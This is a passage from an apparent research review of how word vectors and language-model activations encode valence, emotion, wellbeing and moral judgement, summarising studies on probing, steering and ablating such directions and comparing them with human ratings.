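The researchers then correlated the scores with published ratings. For 399 English words that American college students had rated in the 1980s, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88, depending on which of seven sets of vectors they used. For the other languages, they translated the 50 words, had native speakers check the translations, and compared the scores with ratings by speakers of each language. The correlations were 0.85 for Chinese and Portuguese, 0.83 for Spanish, 0.80 for German, 0.79 for Polish and 0.73 for Turkish. Vectors from English text of each decade between 1800 and 1990 gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 with the students' ratings, so the pleasantness ordering in text from the early 1800s is much the same as the students'.

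Other associations varied more across the seven languages. Toney-Wails and Caliskan measured how strongly each language's vectors link flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness, and men with science and women with the arts. The variance between languages was 0.13 for flowers and insects and 0.45 for gender and science. Part of the variation in the gender and science result comes from grammar, since most of the Polish science words in the test are feminine nouns.

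This stability is good evidence that ordinary text contains a valence direction, but it is weaker evidence about approval. The students' list contained words high and low in pleasantness, which are easy to tell apart. Toney-Wails and Caliskan deliberately left out words for social groups, where attitudes have changed most since 1800. Among the 143 words that all seven sets of ratings share, the ratings differed most for "execution". Its translations may differ in meaning, or people may feel differently about the death penalty. A list with few contested words can't show whether vectors change when people's approval does.

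Word vectors did less well on a harder test in *A Cross-linguistic Study into the Contribution of Affective Connotation*, for which De Deyne, Cabana and colleagues collected judgements of how related words are in English, Rioplatense Spanish and Mandarin. Valence was one of the main factors behind people's judgements in all three languages, but word vectors captured this structure only partly. A method that searches for valence with 50 well-chosen words can find it even if valence affects the overall similarity of word vectors less than it affects people's judgements.

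### Evaluative axes inside language models

Large language models also contain word vectors. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix before its layers process the context. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined whether these tables contain the dimensions that Osgood and colleagues found in human ratings.

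The human ratings come from a survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the population of the United States. Each word received an average of 24 ratings on each scale. The analysis covers 301 words that are single tokens in the models, and 28 scales such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. Two of the excluded scales would have been useful for studying approval. Liberal–conservative was left out because its ratings varied too much for reliable averages, and deserving–undeserving because too few pairs of antonyms were found for it.

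To find the direction for a scale, the researchers took ten pairs of antonyms, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "awful". They subtracted the vector of each negative word from that of its positive partner, scaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the results:

direction = (1/10) Σ (positive word − negative word) / ‖positive word − negative word‖

The scaling stops one widely separated pair from dominating the average, and the averaging reduces the peculiarities of any single pair. A word's score on the scale is its cosine similarity with the direction. In Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlation between these scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed similar but somewhat weaker patterns.

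The relations between scales also resembled those in the survey. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity of two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with how closely people's ratings on the two scales agree. Many pairs of directions were nearly at right angles, with cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, all 28 directions could be at right angles to each other, so lack of space does not explain the overlap.

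The first three principal components of the words' scores on the 28 scales accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variance. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11 percent.

| Component | Human survey | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| First | Evaluation: bad–good, sick–healthy | Evaluation: bad–good loads highest |
| Second | Potency: "lazy" and "soft" against "sword" and "army" | Vibrancy: blank–colorful, bland–savory |
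| Third | Activity: "chair" and "box" against "tornado" and "puppies" | Activity: excited–calm, fast–slow |

Evaluation was the first component in the survey and in all three Gemma models. Vibrancy, Kozlowski and colleagues' name for a dimension that runs from "plain" and "base" to "spicy" and "fiery", replaced potency. Evaluation is therefore the part of Osgood's structure that the models reproduce best. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026), a follow-up that used activations instead of the embedding matrix, again found that the first component matched human evaluation and that the next two matched less well.

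### Side effects of moving a word

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the overlap between directions affects what a model says. They asked each model which of two antonyms it associated more with a word, for example whether "winter" is more kind or cruel, and recorded the probability of each answer. They averaged over ten pairs of antonyms, and over both orders of each pair so that a preference for the option named first would not distort the result.

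They then shifted the word's vector along one scale's direction by 35 percent of the vector's length, restored its original length, and asked the model about the other scales again. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call winter kind.

This side effect is to be expected, because moving a vector a distance *c* along one direction changes its projection on another by *c* times the cosine between them. With a step of 0.35 and a cosine of 0.3, the word also moves by about 0.1 on the other scale, before the correction for length. In the models' answers, the side effect was also larger when the cosine between two directions was higher, and this relation was statistically significant in every model. In the smallest Gemma model, answers shifted by about 10 percentage points on average for the most closely aligned pairs.

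This means that an evaluative direction combines "good" with "kind", "beautiful" and other qualities people tend to rate alike. If a developer pushed a model's representation of a policy towards "good", the model might also describe the policy as kinder and more attractive, although nobody had judged it on either. These qualities may be linked because people see them as related, as they did in the survey. The links may also come partly from writing habits, since texts that praise something often praise it in several ways at once. The experiment can't separate these explanations because both would produce the same correlations.

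The directions overlap only partly, so it may be possible to separate them. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, only 9 percent of each one's squared length (0.3 × 0.3) lies along the other. Testing the remainder requires examples in which qualities that usually occur together do not, such as a kind lie or an ugly but welcome power station.

### What whitening removes

One possible remedy is whitening, a transformation that Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed. It rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. It does this by multiplying each vector by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the vectors' entries vary together. Directions that overlapped because of a few high-variance dimensions move closer to right angles, and steering along one of them affects the others less.

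When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the vectors, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent, enough to lower a correlation of 0.5 to 0.4. They conclude that the overlap between directions carries meaning. If people partly judge how kind something is by how good it seems, a kindness direction that no longer overlaps with goodness will match their ratings less well.

Whitening may also have lowered the correlations because it magnifies dimensions along which the vectors barely vary, and some of these may contain mostly noise. Removing only the overlap between two chosen directions would be a fairer test. Still, the result shows a drawback of using a general transformation to make directions separable. It also makes agreement with average ratings a questionable target for an approval direction. If raters mark a beautiful thing as kinder than it is, a direction that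 correctly separates kindness from beauty should agree with them less.

### A direction for the label "approval"

In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) fitted directions in GloVe vectors to human labels instead of building them from antonyms. With the norms of Warriner and colleagues, the correlation between fitted and actual ratings was 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. The valence direction combines several standards. The words nearest its positive end concern beauty and excellence ("stunning", "superb") or celebration, while those nearest its negative end concern crime or express moral condemnation ("heinous", "despicable").

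Plisiecki then fitted a direction to the label "approval" itself, which is rarer. He used 58,009 Reddit comments that raters had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, he represented a comment by a weighted average of its word vectors and fitted a direction to the share of raters who had chosen that emotion. The fit was poor for approval (a correlation of 0.17) and disapproval (0.21), and much better for gratitude (0.45) and admiration (0.44).

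The words nearest the approval direction were terms of reasoning and argument, such as "plausible", "logically", "therefore" and "nevertheless". After Plisiecki removed what all 27 emotions had in common, the approval direction's cosine similarity with the valence direction was 0.29, compared with 0.46 for admiration and 0.59 for love. One plausible reason is that raters used "approval" for comments that agree with a previous point, which on Reddit often contain an argument. Averaging word vectors also discards word order and handles negation badly, so "I can't fault this" may look like criticism. The nearest words are only a hint because the fit is so weak. They suggest that a researcher who relies on the label "approval" may find agreement, while favourable judgements of people and their work appear under "admiration".

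### Comparing axes between languages

If valence has the same direction in different languages, a direction fitted to one group's ratings might serve for others. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki tested this in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026), using published ratings of Polish, English and French words. They took word vectors that other researchers had rotated into a common space so that translations lie close together, and fitted a separate direction to each language's ratings. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the cosine similarity between these directions.

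| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

Sikora and colleagues conclude that the languages mostly share valence but differ more on arousal and dominance. The results clearly support this for English and Polish. For English and French the intervals overlap, and for Polish and French there is no gap between valence and the other two. The French directions are based on only 993 words, compared with 3,584 for Polish and 13,541 for English, so they are probably noisier, which would lower all the French figures.

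To see where the languages differ, the researchers looked for words that lie along the difference between the Polish and English directions. For arousal, the Polish side had words for violence and illness, while the English side had words for art and decoration. The differences in valence were harder to interpret, and some groups of words, such as Polish place names, were clearly accidents of the source text. Because each direction was fitted to human ratings, the high cosines reflect agreement between raters as well as similarity between the texts.

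A further problem is that a valence direction that seems to work in several languages may partly reflect how English speakers feel about the words' translations. In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) trained probes on the internal representations of three multilingual language models, using emotion words in English, Spanish, French and Mandarin. The probes consistently recovered valence more easily than arousal. For French and Spanish words, however, they recovered the ratings of the English translations more easily than native speakers' ratings of the original words.

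## Valence directions in the activations of language models

A language model's stored vector for "happy" is the same in "I'm happy" and "I'm not happy". To predict what comes next, the model has to distinguish the two sentences, which it does by adding information from earlier words to each token's activation, layer by layer. A direction in its activations could therefore track the tone of a whole sentence. So far, researchers have looked mainly for directions of sentiment, valence and emotion, which are closely related to approval and probably easier to find.

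### From a single unit to a direction

Early evidence that predicting text can produce such a representation came from a network that predates today's large language models. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the network came to represent sentiment in a single unit. When Radford and his colleagues held that unit at a positive or negative value and had the network generate text, it wrote clearly favourable or unfavourable reviews.

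*VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) measured how context changes the valence of words in GPT-2, a 12-layer transformer from 2019. It used the same pleasant and unpleasant words as ValNorm, the test for word vectors in the previous section, but measured valence in the activations at each layer. Each word was placed in a nearly empty context ("This is WORD"), a random one from Reddit, one that matched its rating (for a pleasant word, "It is very pleasant to think of WORD") and one that clashed with it. At layer 8, the empty, random and clashing contexts gave almost the same correlation with human ratings, so the measured valence depended mostly on the word itself. By layer 11, the correlation was 0.76 in the empty context but 0.55 in the clashing one, as expected if the activation had taken on the tone of the sentence.

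In the top layer, the correlation was only 0.32 even in the empty context. It rose to 0.76 when Wolfe and Caliskan removed a few dominant principal components, which seem to be used for grammar and next-word prediction. So a valence signal can be present but masked by larger, unrelated variation.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks. When they ablated it, a model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. A model that had got 90 percent right, where guessing gets 50, would fall to about 60. Nearly half of the loss came from ablating the direction at commas alone. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must have been storing a summary of the preceding words there.

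### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a much larger study of one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made a vector for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "proud" and "desperate". They had the model write 12 short stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories. They then fed the stories back to the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion is a difference of means:

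vector(emotion) = mean activation on its 1,200 stories − mean activation across all emotions

Some of what remained in the vectors had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the top principal components of the model's activations on emotionally neutral text, enough to explain half the variance, and removed them from every vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

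The first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors accounts for 26 percent of their variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an earlier study of human ratings, positions on this component correlated at 0.81 with rated pleasantness. The second component accounts for 15 percent of the variance and correlated at 0.66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising because they expect simple word embeddings to show a similar structure. The percentages describe variation among the emotion vectors, so they don't show that valence is the largest source of variation in the model's activations generally.

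The vectors also respond to context in ways that a stored word vector can't. In early layers, the vector for an emotion is active at the emotion word in both "feeling" and "not feeling" sentences. By late layers, its activation in the negated sentence has dropped to nearly zero. In another test, a user writes that they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raises the activation of the "terrified" vector in late layers.

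This last example also shows that a vector does not always track the speaker's feelings. On eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply, the vectors' activations at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with those just before the model's answer. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode whichever emotion is relevant to the current and upcoming words. To look for a lasting record of one character's emotional state, they trained another probe on varied dialogues. It did well on held-out dialogues of the same kinds, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little discernible emotion. They suspect it had learned quirks of the training data.

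A high reading on the "proud" direction could come from the user's pride, a character's pride, or the tone of the reply the model is about to write. The reading doesn't show who approves, what they approve of, or what standard they use, which is a serious gap for anyone looking for a representation of human approval.

### Effects on the model's choices

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors influence what the model prefers. They listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. The scores correlated positively with how strongly the activities activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively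 with how strongly they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

They then steered the model at the words naming half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77 percent of comparisons. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering with a vector correlated strongly (0.85) with that vector's original correlation with preference.

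This is good evidence that the emotion vectors affect choices, but it doesn't separate valence from approval. Defrauding pensioners is unpleasant to contemplate as well as widely condemned, and being trusted is both pleasant and admired. A test of approval would need activities in which pleasantness and approval differ, such as giving a patient bad news kindly or enjoying a cruel joke. Steering at the name of an activity may also change what the activity seems to involve, much as moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made models more likely to call winter kind.

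In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran an experiment in which the options initially had no meaning. The model "visited" two places with names such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers added a valence vector during visits to one zone, then switched it off and asked the model where it wanted to continue. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. This could have happened simply because the model could reread the cheerful sentences it had written about that zone.

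In a second version, the model wrote all its sentences without steering, so the visible text was identical in every condition. Berg and Kaiser steered only while the model processed the finished text and filled its cache, the stored results for earlier tokens that a transformer uses when it writes later ones. The stored valence still shifted the model's choice between the zones. The effect was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. It was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it carried over to predictions of what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. The models seem to have associated the valence with the place, regardless of who visited it.

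To see when this behaviour arises in training, Berg and Kaiser compared successive versions of OLMo-2-32B. The effect was nearly absent after the initial training on text and small after training on example answers. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. Preference training therefore seems to strengthen the link between valence and choice, at least in this model.

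### Replications in open models

Anthropic doesn't release the weights of its models, so other researchers have repeated the first part of the study on models they can inspect. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with only nine stories per emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original more closely, with 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used the base version of Gemma-2-27B, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant.

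| Model | Correlation with rated valence | Correlation with rated arousal | Layer of the valence result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | about two thirds through |
| Gemma-2-27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 31 of 46 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 | 16 of 42 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 31 of 32 |

The figures for the last two models are the best from any layer, while the others come from a layer fixed in advance, so the comparison somewhat favors the last two. Still, all four models have a clear valence component. It appears in a base model, so it can't come from assistant training. Hollowell also found a correlation of 0.48 in the stored token vectors, before any layer had processed the context, so the layers strengthen an existing pattern.

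Arousal appears less consistently than valence. Hollowell found it only with the full set of 171 emotions and in late layers, and so does not count it as replicated. Van der Ben and colleagues found that it depended on whether Gemma or Apertus wrote the stories. In both models, the correlation was above 0.40 on Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 on Apertus's.

Valence also emerges at different depths in the study's two models. In Apertus-8B, the correlation between the first component and valence is near zero for the first half of the network, then rises above 0.60 by layer 21. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaks early and drops sharply around layer 18. The arrangement of the emotion vectors changes little as this happens, so the model probably still represents valence, but valence is no longer the component with the most variance.

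Even where valence is easy to read, its direction can change from layer to layer. On Apertus's own stories, the valence directions from any two of its layers had a cosine similarity of at most 0.49. A vector from one layer may therefore fail at another, although van der Ben and colleagues ran no steering experiments to test this. In Gemma-2-27B, by contrast, Hollowell found that the arrangement of the emotions is almost identical from layer 27 to layer 34. A developer would have to find the right layer separately for each model.

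The choice of token also matters. Hollowell looked at where each emotion vector was most active in ordinary documents. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. At least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that don't express a concept. This fits Tigges and colleagues' finding that models summarize sentiment at commas, and it means a probe applied only to emotional words would miss much of the signal.

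### Steering towards joy and anger

A high correlation doesn't show that moving activations along a direction will change what a model writes. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether it does in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They trained linear probes to distinguish joy from anger in Reddit comments and used the probes' weights as steering vectors at three layers. The prompt was just "Write one sentence", so any emotion in the answer should come from the steering. Three people rated 80 sentences for valence and coherence from 1 to 10, without knowing how each sentence had been produced.

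| Steering towards | Mean valence | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 7.29 | 8.45 |
| Anger | 1.08 | 2.43 |

The difference in valence is very large, and no rater gave any anger sentence more than 3. But about half of the words in the anger sentences were not recognizable English, and roughly 40 percent of the recognizable ones were expletives. The sentences' low valence shows that the vector makes the model swear, but it doesn't show that the model can use the direction to express an unfavourable judgement of something.

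The experiment also had neither a condition without steering nor one with a random vector of the same size. Sentences about nothing in particular may be mildly pleasant anyway, in which case part of the 7.29 would not be due to steering. Steering with a random vector would have shown how much of the incoherence any vector of that size would cause.

Choi and Weber suspect that steering towards anger pushes activations into regions that the model never encounters in normal use. In their maps of three models' emotion representations, positive and negative emotions form the two arms of a V, with neutral at the point. A straight line from joy to anger crosses the empty space between the arms. Steering through neutral instead did not improve coherence, which was 2.40, compared with 2.47 for the direct route. This result neither confirms nor rules out their explanation. They also describe the curvature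 as modest, so a straight line is a fair approximation over short distances.

### Good news and bad news at different layers

Representing valence as a single direction assumes that good and bad are opposite ends of one line. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) questions this assumption using three small models with between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Venkatesh used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which layers carry the information. The prompts came in 100 sets of three, one with good news, one with bad news and one neutral. In one set, the user says they were accepted to their dream PhD program, were rejected from it, or received an email about it.

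Venkatesh replaced the activations of the neutral run with those from the good-news or bad-news run, one layer at a time, and measured whether the model's next word shifted towards or away from a list of warm words such as "congratulations" and "wonderful". Bad news had its largest effect 14 to 27 percent of the way through the network, and good news 53 to 66 percent of the way through. In 69 to 85 percent of the sets, the good and bad versions moved the output in opposite directions from the same neutral prompt, so the models were responding not only to the topic.

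Venkatesh suggests that valence involves two processes instead of one axis, but also raises a simpler explanation, that words such as "rejected" and "failed" signal bad news immediately, while good news takes more context to recognize. The measure's list of "negative" words was "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Most of these are flat rather than negative, so the score partly measures how warm the reply is. Two other word lists gave effects with the same signs, but this check covered the size of the output shifts, not the layers.

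The steering results are more consistent with a single valence axis than the patching results are. Adding the good-news direction made at least 92 percent of neutral prompts more positive in each model, and subtracting it made 70 to 84 percent more negative. At that layer, one direction works fairly well for both good and bad news. Steering with the direction from the early bad-news layer had weak effects in the two Qwen models and reversed effects in the Llama model. For now, the study supports the claim that the most informative layer depends on the kind of news more strongly than the claim that positive and negative valence are separate.

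### One axis in fourteen models

Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of whether different models share a valence direction, in *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*. They wrote nine very short stories, one each for joy, tenderness, inspiration, amusement, anger, disgust, fear, sadness and a neutral state. In the joy story, an unexpected acceptance letter arrives. A language model paraphrased each story 50 times, and the researchers averaged the activations for each emotion at the second-to-last layer. The first principal component of the nine averages is the valence axis.

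They checked the axis against human judgement using descriptions of 28 emotional film clips that 123 people had watched and rated. The table shows how well each model's axis scores for the descriptions correlated with the average ratings.

| Result | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Qwen3 in six sizes, Mistral-7B | 0.93–0.94 |
| Middling | Llama-4-Scout, Gemma-27B, Gemma-4-31B, Phi-2 | 0.65–0.83 |
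| Fail | Pythia-1.4B, TinyLlama-1.1B, BLOOM-560M | 0.03–0.28 |

With 28 clips, a correlation below about 0.37 could easily arise by chance, so the three models that scored below that show no reliable valence axis. All three are small and older, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 0.93. Radwan and colleagues attribute the difference to modern training methods.

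Six of the seven models that passed belong to the Qwen3 family, which weakens the case for a universal axis. Within Qwen3, the axes of different sizes agreed almost perfectly (0.995 on average). Agreement between Qwen3 and other families averaged 0.585, lowered by the three models that failed, but agreement with Mistral was 0.94. Some middling results may come from reading the wrong layer. Radwan and colleagues found that valence in Gemma-4 models is clearest at the first layer, and van der Ben and colleagues saw it fade in the later layers of a Gemma-4 model.

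The axis passed several controls. On film reviews, the axis from Qwen3-4B reached an AUC of 0.832, meaning that a random positive review scored higher than a random negative one 83 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced the content words of the stories with made-up words, the AUC fell to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Random directions did no better. An axis built the same way for arousal barely matched people's ratings of text, so the method doesn't produce a good axis for every dimension of emotion.

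The axis transferred less well across languages. Qwen3-4B's axis performed at chance on English reviews when it was built from Japanese, Arabic or Russian stories, although the axis from a model with more multilingual training did transfer. Axes built from English and French stories had a similarity of only 0.16. The word-vector directions in the previous section agreed much better across languages, but those vectors already shared a space.

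Radwan and colleagues also used the method on 20 other concepts, including politeness, sarcasm and envy. Each axis separated the two poles of its own concept with an average AUC of 0.97, but it also separated the poles of the other concepts with an average of 0.83, so the axes are far from independent. In one case, subtracting the politeness axis from the happiness axis raised its AUC for happiness from 0.912 to 0.988 and cut its AUC for politeness from 0.793 to 0.560. The toy example removed pleasantness from approval in the same way. The subtraction worked here because the researchers could use the stories for happiness and politeness to tell the two apart.

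An axis for toxicity was much less successful, with an AUC of only 0.59 on real toxic comments. A language model wrote the stories used to derive the axis, and Radwan and colleagues suspect that they were too mild to resemble actual abuse. An approval direction derived from similarly mild model-written stories could also be poor at detecting real disapproval.

### Removing the axis

Radwan and colleagues tested how much of a model's information about sentiment lies along the valence axis. A classifier trained on the full activations of Qwen3-4B reached an AUC of 0.909 on film reviews. After they ablated the axis, a new classifier trained on the remaining activations reached 0.907.

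The drop of 0.002 is tiny but real, since it was 9.8 standard deviations larger than the average effect of removing a random direction. The axis carries information about sentiment, but a classifier can get nearly all of it from elsewhere in the activations.

Ablating a direction that separates favourable from unfavourable reviews can leave the same information elsewhere in the activations. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with favourable reviews at (1, 1) and unfavourable ones at (−1, −1), and a researcher finds the direction (1, 0). It classifies every review correctly. Ablating it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). A classifier that uses only the first number no longer works, but a new one that uses the second number still classifies every review correctly.

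This also explains why Tigges and colleagues saw such a different result when they ablated a sentiment direction. They left the rest of the model unchanged, so any later layers that relied on the direction lost that input, and accuracy collapsed. Radwan and colleagues used a new classifier that could detect sentiment wherever it remained. The studies used different directions and methods, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but both results could hold for the same model, because it could depend heavily on one direction while others contain much the same information.

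The axis alone also misses much of the sentiment information in the activations, judging by the stronger classifiers that Radwan and colleagues report. They compare its AUC of 0.832 with 0.837 for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. But elsewhere they report 0.951 for a classifier trained on the same number of labels, and the classifier in their ablation experiment reached 0.909.

A direction can therefore carry valence without being the only one that does, so a developer who monitors it can't take a neutral reading as proof that the activation is neutral. Removing the direction may not remove the concept for long, as in the case in the first section where training moved a concept elsewhere. It would be more thorough to keep finding and removing directions until no new classifier beats chance, but this risks removing other concepts that overlap with valence.

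Rewarding a model for a high score on one direction has a similar weakness, because training could raise the score and leave the other carriers unchanged. Radwan and colleagues saw something similar in networks that classify emotions from recordings of brain activity. They tried 25 ways of training these networks to align with the valence axis or related targets. None significantly improved accuracy, and 16 reduced it. In the eight variants they examined more closely, the average activations for each emotion moved further along the axis, but the variation within each emotion, which the classifier also relied on, barely changed.

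## Directions for wellbeing, moral judgement and rated preference

A valence direction tracks how pleasant something is, which is only a rough guide to whether people approve of it. Researchers have also looked for directions that track judgements closer to approval: how good a situation is for the person in it, whether an act is right, and which of two replies a person prefers. Of these, preference matters most in practice because developers already train models on it.

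### Wellbeing

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) tested whether pretrained models represent how good an experience is for the person having it. The data came from the utilitarianism section of ETHICS, a collection of moral test questions. The section contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, which crowdworkers ranked by how pleasant a typical person from the United States would find them. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums.

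The researchers ran each scenario through a model and took a single vector, called an embedding, for the whole text. They computed the principal components of these vectors without using the rankings, then used the rankings to fit a simple classifier on the components. With a single component, the classifier can learn only which end is pleasant and where to set the threshold.

Even so, the first component of text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model, identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. BERT-large, an older Google model that other researchers had trained on all the labelled pairs, scored 74.6 percent.

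The team tried seven prompts. One was the scenario alone, and the others asked how pleasant it was or set up a comparison with phrases such as "is better than". They also tried computing the components from the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. At first this gave a better top result, 73.7 percent against 68.4 for separate embeddings. But Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) got 73.9 percent from separate embeddings of the scenario alone in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, a technical report on the same project, so neither pairing nor a special prompt seems essential.

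Accuracy rose with more components and levelled off between 10 and 50, though the best result in the technical report, 81.84 percent, used 300. With only a few components, Microsoft's DeBERTa models scored little better than chance, and with a single component the larger ones sometimes did worse than the smaller ones. Their embeddings may still contain the information, but not along the directions of greatest variance.

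The result is weaker evidence for a wellbeing direction than the 73.9 percent suggests. Principal components depend on the input texts, which came from a dataset whose makers had set out to vary pleasantness. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that choosing such texts is a form of supervision. The workers judged pleasantness, which is only part of wellbeing. Giving up smoking, for example, is unpleasant at first but improves a person's life, and a ranking by pleasantness would miss that benefit. The dataset's makers also removed scenarios on which workers strongly disagreed.

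### Moral judgement

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) identified the first moral direction in a transformer in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They chose verbs that earlier work had scored as positive, neutral or negative, and put them into questions such as "Should I lie?". For each verb, they averaged BERT's vectors for its questions. They took the first principal component of these averages, which accounted for 25.64 percent of the variance. The moral score of any other phrase is the projection of its vector onto this component.

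To compare these scores with human opinion, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 online participants to answer similar questions with yes or no. The scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online participants'. The direction also picked the more acceptable of two statements in 84.16 percent of 966 pairs from another part of ETHICS. In the table, a human score of 1 means everyone answered yes, and −1 means everyone answered no. BERT's scores are scaled so that "killing people" is −1.

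| Action | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction captures some context, since it separates killing time from killing people. But helping old people scores as barely acceptable, and eating meat scores nearly as badly as having a gun for self-defence. The students split evenly on eating meat, while about 90 percent of the online participants said yes, so no single score could match both groups. The overall correlations are still almost identical.

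The result also depended on the choice of verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues chose them at random, the first component accounted for only 14.73 percent of the variance on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best. As in the wellbeing study, the choice of inputs supplied some of the information that labels would otherwise provide.

These experiments don't show whether the direction represents morality specifically or good and bad in general. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tests this in 14 open models, using pairs of phrases that differ by only a few words, with one version better by a particular standard. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and others differ in prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip. Other pairs concern etiquette,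 aesthetics or evidence, and some only describe good or bad things, such as a good or bad harvest. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories confirmed 227 of the pairs.

The researchers computed a direction as the difference of means between the better and worse versions of the non-moral pairs that involve a norm. Adding it to the activations made all 14 models judge everything more favourably, including child care, camping preparations and harvests. A direction computed from the moral pairs was similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94 depending on the model.

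The components that produce moral judgements also overlap with those that produce judgements about other norms. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In each model, Liga and colleagues selected the ten heads that most affected the answer to moral prompts, then measured how much those heads contributed to judgements of new pairs. The heads contributed the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms when the prompt contained the word "morally", and a slightly smaller share for moral pairs when it didn't. On longer texts from ETHICS, removing these heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads.

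In another set of pairs, something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, as when someone wins or loses a village raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the ten heads contributed as much to these judgements as to judgements of conduct. People don't approve of a raffle winner for winning, so these heads respond to something broader than approval.

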